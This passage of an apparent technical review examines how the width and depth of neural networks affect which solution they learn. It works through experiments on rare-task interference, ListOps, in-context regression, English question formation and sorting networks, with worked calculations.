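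Their smallest example is a network with a single unit and two unrelated tasks. The unit points in a direction at an angle $\theta$ from the common task's feature towards the rare task's feature. An example of the rare task increases $\theta$, and each example of the common task shrinks it again. After $G$ common examples, what remains is approximately

$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0,$$

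where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, about 14% of the progress survives 100 common examples, and practically nothing survives 1,000.

A wider network can avoid this because it has room to learn the common tasks almost completely. Those tasks then produce little error, and so only weak gradients. The researchers tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presenting it in one large batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next one, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

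Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained models from the open OLMo family at five sizes, from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into this text. For these tasks, they chose 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. One task was to say whether the first of two tokens had the smaller number. The other was to add the two numbers modulo 100 and give the matching token. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and they kept half for testing. The tasks appeared at rates from about a thousand examples per training batch to one every ten batches.

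Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models needed, and they also succeeded on examples they had not trained on. When the comparison task was fairly frequent, all sizes followed nearly the same curve of task loss against general language loss, so larger models just moved along it faster. When each batch contained only one example of the task, the smaller models left the shared curve one by one and levelled off at different losses. This is harder to explain by slower learning alone.

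Spacing mattered in the language models too. The researchers compared one example in every batch with 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 examples every 100 batches. The total number of examples was the same, but the longest gaps led to a higher task loss.

To measure interference, they computed the gradient that would best improve the comparison task and checked how closely the gradients from actual training matched it. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions, and looked only at the neurons most involved in the task:

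| Model | Whole batch, when it included the task | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | Unstable from batch to batch | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million parameters | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Almost unrelated |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

Ordinary text had almost no effect in the direction that mattered for the task in the largest of these three models, but a large and erratic effect in the smallest. The average of 0.10 is positive, which on its own would mean that ordinary text helped with the task, so the evidence for interference is the variation between batches. Part of the difference between the models may arise only because random directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions.

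Four of the five models have 16 layers, so the results mainly concern width. All five used the same learning rate, so some of the small models' difficulty could come from a rate that didn't suit their width.

These experiments are about which tasks a model learns, and what they imply about competing solutions depends on the training data. Suppose a simple rule gives the right answer to nearly every example and a more complicated rule also handles some rare exceptions. A small model might learn the simple rule and ignore the exceptions, while a large one learns the complicated rule. Making the exceptions more common should remove the difference. If it doesn't, competition from common examples is probably not the cause. In a fully ambiguous task, however, there are no exceptions, so only the number of features each rule requires could favour one of them.

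### When extra tasks make a smaller model sufficient

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding tasks can make each one easier for a small model, although competition for capacity suggests the opposite. The researchers trained small transformers on ListOps, which consists of nested expressions such as the maximum of 2, 3 and the sum of 4 and 5. The operations included maximum, minimum, median, addition and multiplication, with sums and products usually taken modulo 20. The networks wrote out intermediate steps before the answer. Each network applied a single layer four times, so only width varied between them.

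For each set of operations, Both et al. fitted a curve of accuracy against parameter count and treated the point where it reached 80% of its highest level as the minimum size for learning the task. Addition on its own had one of the highest thresholds. Training on multiplication as well lowered the threshold for addition by a factor of 2.5 or 3.6, depending on which of their reported figures is used. Networks trained first on maximum and median could then learn addition at about a seventh of the usual size.

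A network between the two thresholds fails to learn addition alone but learns it alongside multiplication. This is strong evidence that the network can represent a way of adding, and that including multiplication changed whether training found it.

Not every combination helped. Addition gained nothing from an operation that alternately adds and subtracts, even though the two look similar. Multiplication helped only when the modulus was not prime. The researchers found a likely reason in the networks' embeddings. Training on multiplication with a non-prime modulus grouped numbers by properties such as odd and even. Networks trained on both addition and multiplication also had this grouping, but it was weak in networks trained on addition alone. In a network trained on maximum, median and addition, similar structure appeared in the embeddings before accuracy on addition rose.

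They tested the idea by scrambling the addition table so that it no longer followed the order of the numbers. Training on maximum and median then made the task harder, although it had made ordinary addition easier. This result also helps reconcile their findings with those of Huang and colleagues, whose regression tasks were designed to share no features. Unrelated tasks like these compete for a model's capacity, but features learned for one task can be useful for a related one.

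A minimum size measured by accuracy therefore depends on both the model and its training mixture. It is also weak evidence of which method the model learned. Networks that learned addition with the help of multiplication may add differently from larger ones that learned addition alone. Differences in their embeddings make this plausible, but the researchers did not identify the algorithms.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

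Even if models of both sizes can learn either solution, size could affect which one they favour. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied transformers that must work out a task from examples in their input. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own mixture of eight kinds of balls. The network saw a series of draws from one urn and had to predict the next ball. Training used a fixed set of urns, and two rules described what the networks learned:

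- *Memorizing.* Work out which of the training urns the draws probably came from, and average the contents of those urns accordingly.
- *Generalizing.* Ignore the training urns and use the counts. If 5 of the first 12 balls are red, the probability of red is $(5+1)/(12+8) = 0.30$.

Memorizing predicts the training urns better, but a memorizing network has to store every urn. Generalizing is simpler and also works for new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues described the balance between the two with a formula. Writing $t$ for the number of training steps, it is

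$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right).$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing rule's loss is than the generalizing rule's on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the memorizing and generalizing rules, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each rule needs. The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' outputs, and these are unrelated to the exponents in the scaling formula above. The first term is the evidence for memorizing, which grows with training, and the second is the penalty for its extra complexity. The predicted output is an average of the two rules' outputs, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorizing rule.

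Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. Later the evidence can overcome the penalty, and the network shifts towards memorizing. With more training tasks, the memorizing rule becomes more complex, so the shift comes later. The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well across different widths, input lengths and numbers of dimensions, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 in a regression version of the task.

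Model size affects the outcome through $\beta$. Networks with wider MLPs memorized more, and the fitted value of $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. Even a small drop in $\beta$ can change which solution is learned. Suppose memorizing has a complexity of 10,000 bits and generalizing has a complexity of 1,000. The penalty on memorizing is then 47 if $\beta = 0.5$ but only 17 if $\beta = 0.4$. If the evidence for memorizing has reached 30, a narrow network with $\beta = 0.5$ still generalizes, while a wide one with $\beta = 0.4$ memorizes.

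Here the larger model learns the solution that does worse on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less, but the experiment does not show that this causes the difference. They fitted $\beta$ to networks of each width, so its decline describes the effect of width but does not explain it. They also acknowledge that a rule's compressed file size is only a rough guide to how hard the rule is for a transformer to implement.

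The formula has a further consequence for comparisons across sizes. The network switches when the evidence equals the penalty, at

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and nothing else changed with width, the narrow network in the example would take about eight times as long to switch as the wide one. Two models stopped at the same step could then follow different rules simply because one switches later. If the narrow network still hasn't switched long after the predicted time, something other than speed must explain its preference.

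A trade-off can also involve something other than complexity. One proposed explanation of the sorting result is that training favours the solution that needs smaller weights. Such explanations predict that a model of either size could hold either solution if it started close enough to it. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer nearly all of their sorting networks by changing the starting scale, which fits that prediction, at least at the size they tested.

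### More or less variation between runs

Size may also change how widely runs are scattered among solutions, even when the most common solution stays the same. If $s_i$ is the share of solution $i$ at a given size, two runs of that size end in different solutions with probability

$$1 - \sum_i s_i^2.$$

Suppose half of the small models learn solution A and the rest are split equally among five other solutions. Two randomly chosen small models will differ 70% of the time. If 90% of the large models learn A and the remaining 10% all learn the same one of the other five, two large models will differ only 18% of the time. A researcher who trained one model of each size would find different solutions 54% of the time, even though A is the most common solution at both sizes.

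When there are only two solutions, runs vary most if half learn each one, and don't vary if they all learn the same one. Variation can rise and then fall as models grow, as it did in the sorting networks, where runs disagreed at widths between 32 and 80 but not at either end. A claim that larger models vary less therefore needs evidence from more than two sizes.

How much runs vary also depends on the task and the architecture. According to Both and colleagues, their accuracy curves were very consistent between runs when the amount of data was fixed. Liu and colleagues found that training on automata was highly unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued. Altabaa and colleagues used strings with one type of bracket and unlimited nesting to test 27 combinations of model size and method of marking positions. After training on strings of up to 32 symbols, only one combination,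 in a medium-sized model, produced a network that still succeeded on strings of 256 symbols, and it did so in one run out of five. These differences in success may or may not reflect different algorithms.

### "Cannot" and "does not" need different experiments

One example is enough to show that a small model can represent a solution. Researchers can look for one by using control tasks like those of Warstadt and colleagues, writing the weights by hand, giving feedback on intermediate steps, or training first on related tasks, as long as the architecture stays the same. Liu and colleagues reported the best of 20 runs for each automaton, which suits this purpose. If every attempt fails, only a mathematical proof for that size can show that the model cannot represent the solution.

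To show that small models do not usually learn a solution, the researcher has to measure how often they learn it without changing the training procedure. Looking only at the best of 20 runs would be misleading, since a solution learned in 10% of runs has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20. Changing one condition at a time can then help to explain the measured frequencies. Adding more examples of rare cases would test the role of competition for capacity, and starting both sizes of model near each solution would show whether each size can keep it.

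## Depth: experiments on regression in context and question formation

Researchers have compared models of different depths on linear regression in context and on turning English statements into questions. In both tasks, different algorithms give different answers.

In linear regression, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, $y = w \cdot x$, and the task is to find the weights $w$ from examples. In the in-context version, a transformer receives a series of pairs $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$, then a new $x$, and has to predict its $y$. Every series has its own random weights, so the model can't store them in its parameters during training and has to infer them from the pairs.

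### Three rules and their predictions

Write $X$ for the table of example inputs, with one example per row, and $Y$ for the column of outputs. Three textbook rules are candidates for what the model does:

- *Least squares* minimizes the squared error, $\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2$. With fewer examples than weights, many choices of $w$ bring this to zero, and the minimum-norm version takes the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum.
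- *Ridge regression* adds a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$, which pulls the weights towards zero. Its solution is $w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$, where $X^\top$ is $X$ with rows and columns swapped and $I$ is the identity matrix.
- *One step of gradient descent* starts from $w = 0$ and moves once in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. The result is $w = \alpha X^\top Y$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

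Suppose the input (2, 0, 0) has the output 2 and the input (0, 1, 0) has the output 1. Then $X^\top Y$ is (4, 1, 0), and $X^\top X$ has 4, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 therefore divides 4 by 5 and 1 by 2:

| Rule | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Prediction for (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm least squares | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
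| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| One gradient step | $4\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | 0 | $5\alpha$ |

After one gradient step, the first weight is always four times the second, so no value of $\alpha$ reproduces either of the other rules. But on the single test input (1, 1, 0), the gradient step makes the same prediction as ridge regression when $\alpha = 0.26$, and as least squares when $\alpha = 0.4$. Testing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) separately distinguishes all three rules. Testing (0, 0, 1) doesn't help because every rule predicts 0.

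The rules are also related through the ridge penalty $\lambda$. As the penalty shrinks to zero, ridge regression becomes minimum-norm least squares. As it grows, $X^\top X$ matters less beside $\lambda I$, and the solution approaches a gradient step of size $1/\lambda$. A model that moves from one rule to another as it gets deeper might therefore be gradually changing its effective penalty rather than switching procedures.

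### Which rule fits at each depth

An early comparison comes from Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* They trained transformers on series of 40 pairs, mostly with eight-dimensional inputs, and drew both the inputs and the hidden weights from a normal distribution. To measure how far apart two rules are, they used the squared prediction difference:

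$$\text{SPD}(A_1, A_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[(A_1(D)(x') - A_2(D)(x'))^2\right].$$

Here $A(D)(x')$ is what rule $A$ predicts for a new input $x'$ from the examples $D$, and the average is over random examples and inputs. A trained transformer can take the place of either rule.

Their best model had 16 layers and a width of 512. The squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares, adjusted for the number of dimensions, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. When they added noise to the outputs, large models switched to ridge regression, with the penalty that gives the lowest expected error for that amount of noise. This agrees with *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, which describes least squares as the natural answer without noise, ridge regression as the natural answer with Gaussian noise, and gradient descent as a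 way to approximate the answer when computation is limited.

Limited computation is where depth comes in. Akyürek and colleagues varied the number of layers on data without noise, and averaged the differences over series with fewer than eight examples, where many choices of weights fit perfectly:

| Layers | Nearest rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, but a poor match |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
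| 8 or more | Least squares |

They call these regimes algorithmic phases. Each label refers to the closest rule on the list, which may still be a poor match. If the design included a class for models that match no candidate, the one-layer models would probably belong in it.

Akyürek and colleagues chose the best width and number of heads separately for each depth, so their one-layer and eight-layer models may have differed in more than depth. This is a sensible way to find out what the best model of each depth does, but it doesn't isolate the effect of depth. A similar shift appeared when they varied the width on a 16-dimensional problem and chose the depth and number of heads again for each width, which suggests that the phases depend on the model's overall capacity as well as its depth.

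The training data also favour one of the rules, whereas in the bracket task counting and nesting fit the training strings equally well. Minimum-norm least squares has the lowest expected error on noiseless data, even when there are too few examples to determine the weights. In the worked example, the first two true weights must both be 1, and the third could be anything. If new inputs and the third weight come from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared error is 1 for least squares, 1.29 for ridge with a penalty of 1, and at least 1.53 for a gradient step, whatever the step size. Shallow models that resemble ridge regression or a gradient step are therefore doing worse on the training task, so the experiment compares models that don't perform equally well.

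Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside a deep model trained on a four-dimensional problem. A probe could recover $X^\top Y$ from about the seventh layer and the least-squares weights from about the twelfth. We would expect this order if the model were calculating the weights, but all three rules use $X^\top Y$, so finding it doesn't show which rule the model follows. Probing a deep model also doesn't show what a shallow one computes.

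### More steps or a different algorithm

A single attention layer can carry out a gradient step almost directly. The prediction after one step is

$$(\alpha X^\top Y) \cdot x = \alpha \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

An attention head can compare the new input $x$ with each example by taking the dot product $x_i \cdot x$, then add up the outputs $y_i$ weighted by these products. For (1, 1, 0) in the worked example, the sum is $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$, which is then multiplied by $\alpha$. The correspondence is exact only for linear attention, a simplified version that uses the dot products directly as weights. Ordinary attention first converts them into positive weights that add up to 1.

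If each layer performs one step, a model with $L$ layers computes

$$w_L = \alpha \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (I - \alpha X^\top X)^{\ell}\, X^\top Y.$$

The sum is a series approximation to the division in the least-squares formula. In the worked example, the first weight requires dividing by 4, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ the series $0.2 \times (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + \ldots)$ approaches 0.25. The second weight requires dividing by 1, and its series converges more slowly:

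| Steps of size 0.2 | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The phases that Akyürek and colleagues report could instead be a single procedure, gradient descent, that deeper models run for more steps. After four steps, the weights are 0.998 and 0.59. Their squared distance is about 0.02 from ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 (which gives 0.89 and 0.67), 0.11 from the nearest single gradient step and 0.17 from least squares. If these were the only candidates, a model that took four gradient steps would count as using ridge regression. After 16 steps, it would be hard to tell from least squares. The comparison rules that Akyürek and colleagues list include one step over all the examples and one pass through the examples in turn, but not two or four steps over all of them.

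Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, found a case where this happens. They analysed networks of linear attention layers and found that, for inputs with the same variance in every direction, training leads an $L$-layer network to perform $L$ steps of gradient descent with the best step size. The benefit of depth depends on $r$, the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions. On a scale where always predicting 0 has a loss of 1, their expression for the loss works out to $1/(1+r)$ for one layer. With unlimited layers, it is $1-r$ when $r$ is below 1 and zero otherwise. When there are as many examples as dimensions, one layer leaves half the error and unlimited layers leave none. When there are ten times as many examples as dimensions, one layer leaves 9%.

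Depth can also be unnecessary when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others and the pattern is the same in every series. A one-layer network can then learn a separate step size for each direction, but these step sizes fail when the pattern changes. In the worked example, step sizes of 1/4 and 1 turn $X^\top Y$ = (4, 1) into the right weights, (1, 1), in one step. If the examples in the next series are (1, 0) and (0, 2), with the same true weights, $X^\top Y$ is (1, 4) and the same step sizes give (0.25, 4). Bordelon and colleagues found this brittleness at every depth when they trained on a fixed pattern and tested on a new one.

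To prevent the network from storing step sizes, they rotated the pattern at random from one series to the next. The network then had to learn ordinary gradient descent, which works for any pattern, and extra layers helped even with unlimited examples. For inputs whose variance falls off as a power law across directions, the loss follows approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{a}{L^{\beta}} + \frac{b}{N^{\nu\beta}} + \frac{c}{P^{\nu\beta}} + \frac{d}{t^{\beta/(2+\beta)}},$$

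where $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the width, $P$ the number of examples in a series and $t$ the number of training steps. The exponents $\nu$ and $\beta$ describe the inputs and the difficulty of the task, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are constants. Widening a shallow network eventually stops helping, because the term $a/L^{\beta}$ remains. The terms for width and depth shrink at the same rate if $L$ grows in proportion to $N^{\nu}$, which Bordelon and colleagues identify as the best shape for a given amount of computation.

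In this theory, shallow and deep networks repeat the same operation but give different predictions. Whether that counts as a different algorithm is partly a matter of definition, but calling it a change of method would be misleading. Changing the training data does produce what looks like a new method. A network trained on a fixed pattern stores step sizes, while one trained on a rotating pattern learns a general procedure.

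The theory doesn't establish what Akyürek and colleagues' models did, because those models used ordinary attention and MLPs. Bordelon and colleagues found that depth still helped in experiments with ordinary attention, but better performance alone doesn't show which procedure the models used. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) warns that it is unclear whether conclusions from simplified models carry over to standard transformers trained from scratch. Standard transformers do, however, improve in a way that resembles an iterative algorithm.

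Papers also disagree about the simplified models. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) claims that a trained transformer with linear attention mainly learns to calculate the least-squares formula rather than take gradient steps. The formula requires division, which gradient descent replaces with repeated multiplication and addition. Enough gradient steps lead to the same answer, so a deep model that matches least squares could be using either method. Models with two to four layers would be more informative. A researcher could compare their predictions with those of two, three and four gradient steps and of ridge regression, fitting the step size and the penalty on one set of examples and testing the fit on another.

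### Two rules for forming a question

English question formation is closer to a truly ambiguous task, because the question examples used in training fit two different rules. The model has to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while a hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules move "does" in this example.

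The diagnostic sentences put another clause inside the subject, so that the first auxiliary is no longer the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the two rules give:

| Rule | Auxiliary it moves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | "doesn't", the first | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical | "does", from the main clause | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

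Researchers usually score a model by how often it puts the main auxiliary first. A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. Guessing gives about 25%.

R. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen introduced the data sets that most of this work uses, in papers from 2018 and 2020. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) recounts their finding that ordinary recurrent networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data, and that only networks that received each sentence's grammatical structure as part of their input learned it. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) reports the same result, which came from a difference in architecture rather than size.

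Transformers at first seemed no better. Jackson Petty and Robert Frank reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that transformers were the most accurate models on familiar sentences but strongly preferred the linear rule on new ones. Their models had only one to three layers, which left open whether deeper ones would behave differently.

### Depth in pre-trained models

One way to get hierarchical behaviour is to train the model on ordinary text first. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) studied which features of a pre-trained model matter most for this. They used versions of T5, a Google transformer with one stack of layers for processing the input and another for generating the output. They trained each pre-trained model further on ambiguous examples, then tested it on diagnostic sentences.

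The number of parameters predicted the results only moderately well. Mueller and Linzen fitted a straight line to accuracy against parameters, with both on the same scale. The slope was 0.70 when the parameters came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider MLPs, and 0.13 when they came from larger embeddings. A model with four layers in each stack had more parameters than a model with twelve much narrower layers, but it did only about as well on questions and significantly worse at turning active sentences into passive ones.

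Mueller and Linzen also pre-trained smaller models themselves, on either 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. With everything else fixed, the models put the main auxiliary first at these rates:

| Layers in each stack | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Accuracy rose with depth up to eight layers and then leveled off. Width also mattered. With eight layers and Wikipedia text, accuracy rose from 7% in the narrowest model to 46% at a width of 512, then fell to 26% at 1,024. Because of that fall, a fitted line can understate the effect of width.

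None of these averages is close to 0% or 100%. If the 49% average came from about half the runs following each rule, the standard deviation between runs would be around 50 points. The reported standard deviations are 10 points or less, so individual runs must have had intermediate scores too. But each run's score is itself an average over several points in training, so a model that went back and forth between rules would look the same as one that mixed them throughout.

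Another weakness of the comparison between depths is that Mueller and Linzen pre-trained each model only once, though they repeated the later training five times. Part of the difference between two and eight layers could come from chance in a single pre-training run. Pre-training on ordinary text also exposes the models to many sentences whose structure favours hierarchical rules, so these experiments are better evidence about how depth affects what a model learns from text than about how depth affects the way a model resolves an ambiguous task from scratch.

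### An inverted U in models trained from scratch

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained models without pre-training and found that earlier researchers had often stopped too soon. Their models quickly reached high accuracy on familiar sentences, but accuracy on diagnostic sentences kept rising long afterwards. At the best depth, average accuracy on the diagnostic questions was below 40% when performance on familiar sentences stopped improving, and not far below 90% after 300,000 steps. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after "grokking", a name for sudden late generalization on small tasks.

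They trained models with ten seeds at each depth from two to ten layers and counted the runs whose diagnostic accuracy passed 80%. Most runs passed at intermediate depths, while the shallowest and deepest models passed rarely or never. This could help explain why earlier models failed, since some had three layers or fewer and others had twelve.

Ten runs per depth are enough to detect a large difference but give only a rough estimate of the share of runs that pass. If eight of ten pass, the 95% Wilson interval for that share is 49% to 94%. If none pass, it is 0% to 28%.

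Murty and colleagues then looked for a property of the networks that follows the same curve. The size of the weights and the concentration of attention on a few positions grew during training at every depth, but neither identified the successful models. A third measure, which did identify them, estimates how well a network that combines words strictly along the branches of a tree can approximate the transformer's internal computation. This score rose during training for all the models and was highest at the depth that generalized best.

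This is some evidence that the models differ in their internal computations as well as in their answers, but it suggests the difference is one of degree. The trees that best fitted the models' computations came to resemble the correct grammatical structure whether or not the models generalized. Shallow and deep models apparently learned much of the same structure but differed in how closely their computations followed it.

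The 80% threshold also counts a run as a failure whether it follows the linear rule perfectly or follows no rule. The inverted U therefore shows the share of runs that reached one solution, but not what the other runs learned. The shallow and the very deep models may have failed in different ways.

### What unstable training does to a final score

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept depth fixed, with six layers for question formation, so their results don't measure an effect of depth. They do help explain what an intermediate score means. They trained 50 seeds on each data set and tested every model at intervals of 2,000 steps. Accuracy on familiar questions was stable in all the runs, but accuracy on diagnostic questions sometimes swung widely. They measured the swings by total variation:

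$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} |\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}|.$$

$\text{Acc}_t$ is the diagnostic accuracy at test $t$, and $|T|$ is the number of tests. When the training data were varied enough, runs with low total variation ended at 0% or 100%, and only unstable runs had intermediate scores. Large swings are also a problem for Murty and colleagues' count, because a run can pass 80% and later fall back below it.

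The rule a stable run followed depended mainly on its training data. The models also had to copy statements, and Qin and colleagues varied the structure of these. Some had a clause inside the subject, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which linguists call centre embedding. Others had the extra clause at the end. Copying doesn't move any auxiliary, so the copied statements never showed which question rule was right. Yet none of the 50 runs trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule, while most of those trained with only centre-embedded statements did.

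The copied statements also had to vary. When they all shared one grammatical pattern, the models applied the hierarchical rule to questions with that pattern or a similar one, and guessed on questions with very different patterns. Training was stable even though the models had no general rule. An intermediate score can therefore come from a model that is still switching between rules, or from one that has settled on different behaviour for different kinds of sentence.

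### Eighty runs at three layers and at six

Zhao and colleagues, who also ran counting and addition experiments, tested depth on the same task. They trained models from 80 seeds at each size for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Murty and colleagues did. They kept the width, number of heads and learning rate the same. In their training data, 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded.

With three layers, the scores on diagnostic questions formed a single cluster around 70%, and few runs reached 100%. With six layers, most runs reached 100% and some ended at 0%. Zhao and colleagues also measured the six-layer models' loss, which has no right-or-wrong threshold, and the runs still formed separate clusters.

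Average accuracy would be a poor summary of this change. Suppose 70% of the six-layer runs had learned the hierarchical rule and the rest the linear one. The average would then be 70% at both depths, although hardly any six-layer run would score near 70%.

At three layers, few runs matched either candidate rule. At six layers, most runs followed one or the other, depending on the seed. Added depth made the models more consistent and both rules more common. On this evidence, models go from following no identified rule to following one of two as depth increases, rather than switching from a small model's rule to a large model's rule.

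Zhao and colleagues conclude that three-layer models lack the capacity to learn either rule. That may be true under this training procedure, but three layers can probably represent at least one of the rules. Moving the first auxiliary is simple, and Petty and Frank's models strongly preferred that rule with no more than three layers. Their models had separate stacks for reading and writing, so the comparison isn't exact. Control tasks for each rule, like those of Warstadt and colleagues, would help settle the question.

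It is also possible that the three-layer models do have a rule, and that nobody has named it. Three accounts of the 70% would predict different errors:

- The models follow the hierarchical rule for some kinds of sentence and the linear rule for others. Nearly every error would then consist of moving the first auxiliary, and the errors would fall on the same kinds of sentence in different runs.
- The models know the hierarchical rule only for sentence patterns like those they have copied, and guess on the rest. If 60% of the test sentences were familiar in this sense and guessing were right 25% of the time, the score would be $0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.70$. Some errors would fit neither rule.
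- The models follow the hierarchical rule unreliably, with errors scattered at random. Two runs would then be right together or wrong together on only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of sentences.

Large swings during training seem a less likely explanation, because runs that swung widely should end at scattered scores rather than close together. Measuring total variation for the three-layer runs would settle this. Telling the other explanations apart would require comparing the models' answers sentence by sentence, which is how Li and colleagues discovered that some of their bracket models were following the first symbol. If the three-layer models agreed on far more than 58% of sentences and made the same mistakes, they would share a solution of their own, and the step from three layers to six would be a change of algorithm.

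## Width: an experiment on sorting

The most detailed evidence on width comes from the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues. Extra width seemed to lead these networks to learn the solution that fails on longer lists. Most of the networks have two layers, and one set of runs varied only the width.

### The task and its two solutions

Each training example is a list of 16 different whole numbers from 1 to 256 in random order, followed by a separator. The network must then write the numbers from smallest to largest. Given 40, 7, 23 and a separator, it should write 7, 23, 40. After writing 23, it needs the smallest number in the list that is larger than 23, which is 40. The gap is the difference between the two, here 17.

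The networks have one attention head per layer and no positional encodings, which mark each token's position in a transformer's input. Sorting does not depend on the original order, and without these encodings, lists longer than those in training contain no unfamiliar positions. Training lasted 60,000 steps with 4,096 new lists per step, about 246 million lists in total. The runs differed in their starting weights but received the data in the same order.

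One attention layer is enough for the task. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* describes a single-head network that could sort numbers between 0 and 50 perfectly after about 100 training steps. A two-layer network therefore has one more layer than it needs, and may not use it.

Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from each trained network and counted how many lists it still sorted without a mistake. Some networks, which they call single-stage, kept their full accuracy, while the accuracy of the others, which they call two-stage, fell to about zero. Removing the first attention layer broke every network.

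Counting only perfect lists makes this split look sharper than it may be. If errors are independent, a network that gets each number right 80% of the time would sort only about 3% of 16-number lists perfectly. In a separate group of 40 networks with various list lengths and vocabularies, 15 counted as two-stage if that meant near-zero accuracy on whole lists, and 17 if it meant under 90% accuracy on single numbers. A few networks evidently fall between the two types.

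In a single-stage network, attention usually puts the most weight on the correct next number but also some on larger ones. On average, 3.6 numbers receive more than 4% of the weight. The network can still be right when a wrong number gets the most weight, so the later MLPs probably extract the answer from the weighted mix.

Attention is more concentrated in two-stage networks, with about 1.5 numbers above the same threshold in each layer. The two layers also handle different gap sizes. Without the second attention layer, most of these networks still wrote the correct next number when the gap was 1. For larger gaps, the researchers forced one layer to attend to a chosen number and checked whether the network then wrote it. At a gap of 20, forcing the first layer had almost no direct effect on the answer, while forcing the second nearly always changed it.

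The first layer also seems to narrow the second layer's search. When the researchers made the first layer attend to a number somewhat above the current one, the second layer usually attended to a number between the two. They suggest that the first layer supplies an upper bound, so the second layer has to rank only the numbers below that bound.

### Why longer lists separate the solutions

If a list contains $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$, the mean gap between neighbours in sorted order is

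$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

With $N = 256$, this is $257/17 = 15.1$ for 16 numbers and $257/129 = 1.99$ for 128. The chance that a given gap equals 1 is $K/N$. The chance that three neighbouring gaps all equal 1, so that four numbers in the list are consecutive, grows much faster:

| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Chance that a gap is 1 | Chance that three neighbouring gaps are all 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
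| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

A training list of 16 numbers has 15 gaps, and on average about one of them is 1, so a network that couldn't handle an isolated gap of 1 would not sort training lists perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues describe small gaps as rare in training, but the unusual inputs are lists with several close numbers together.

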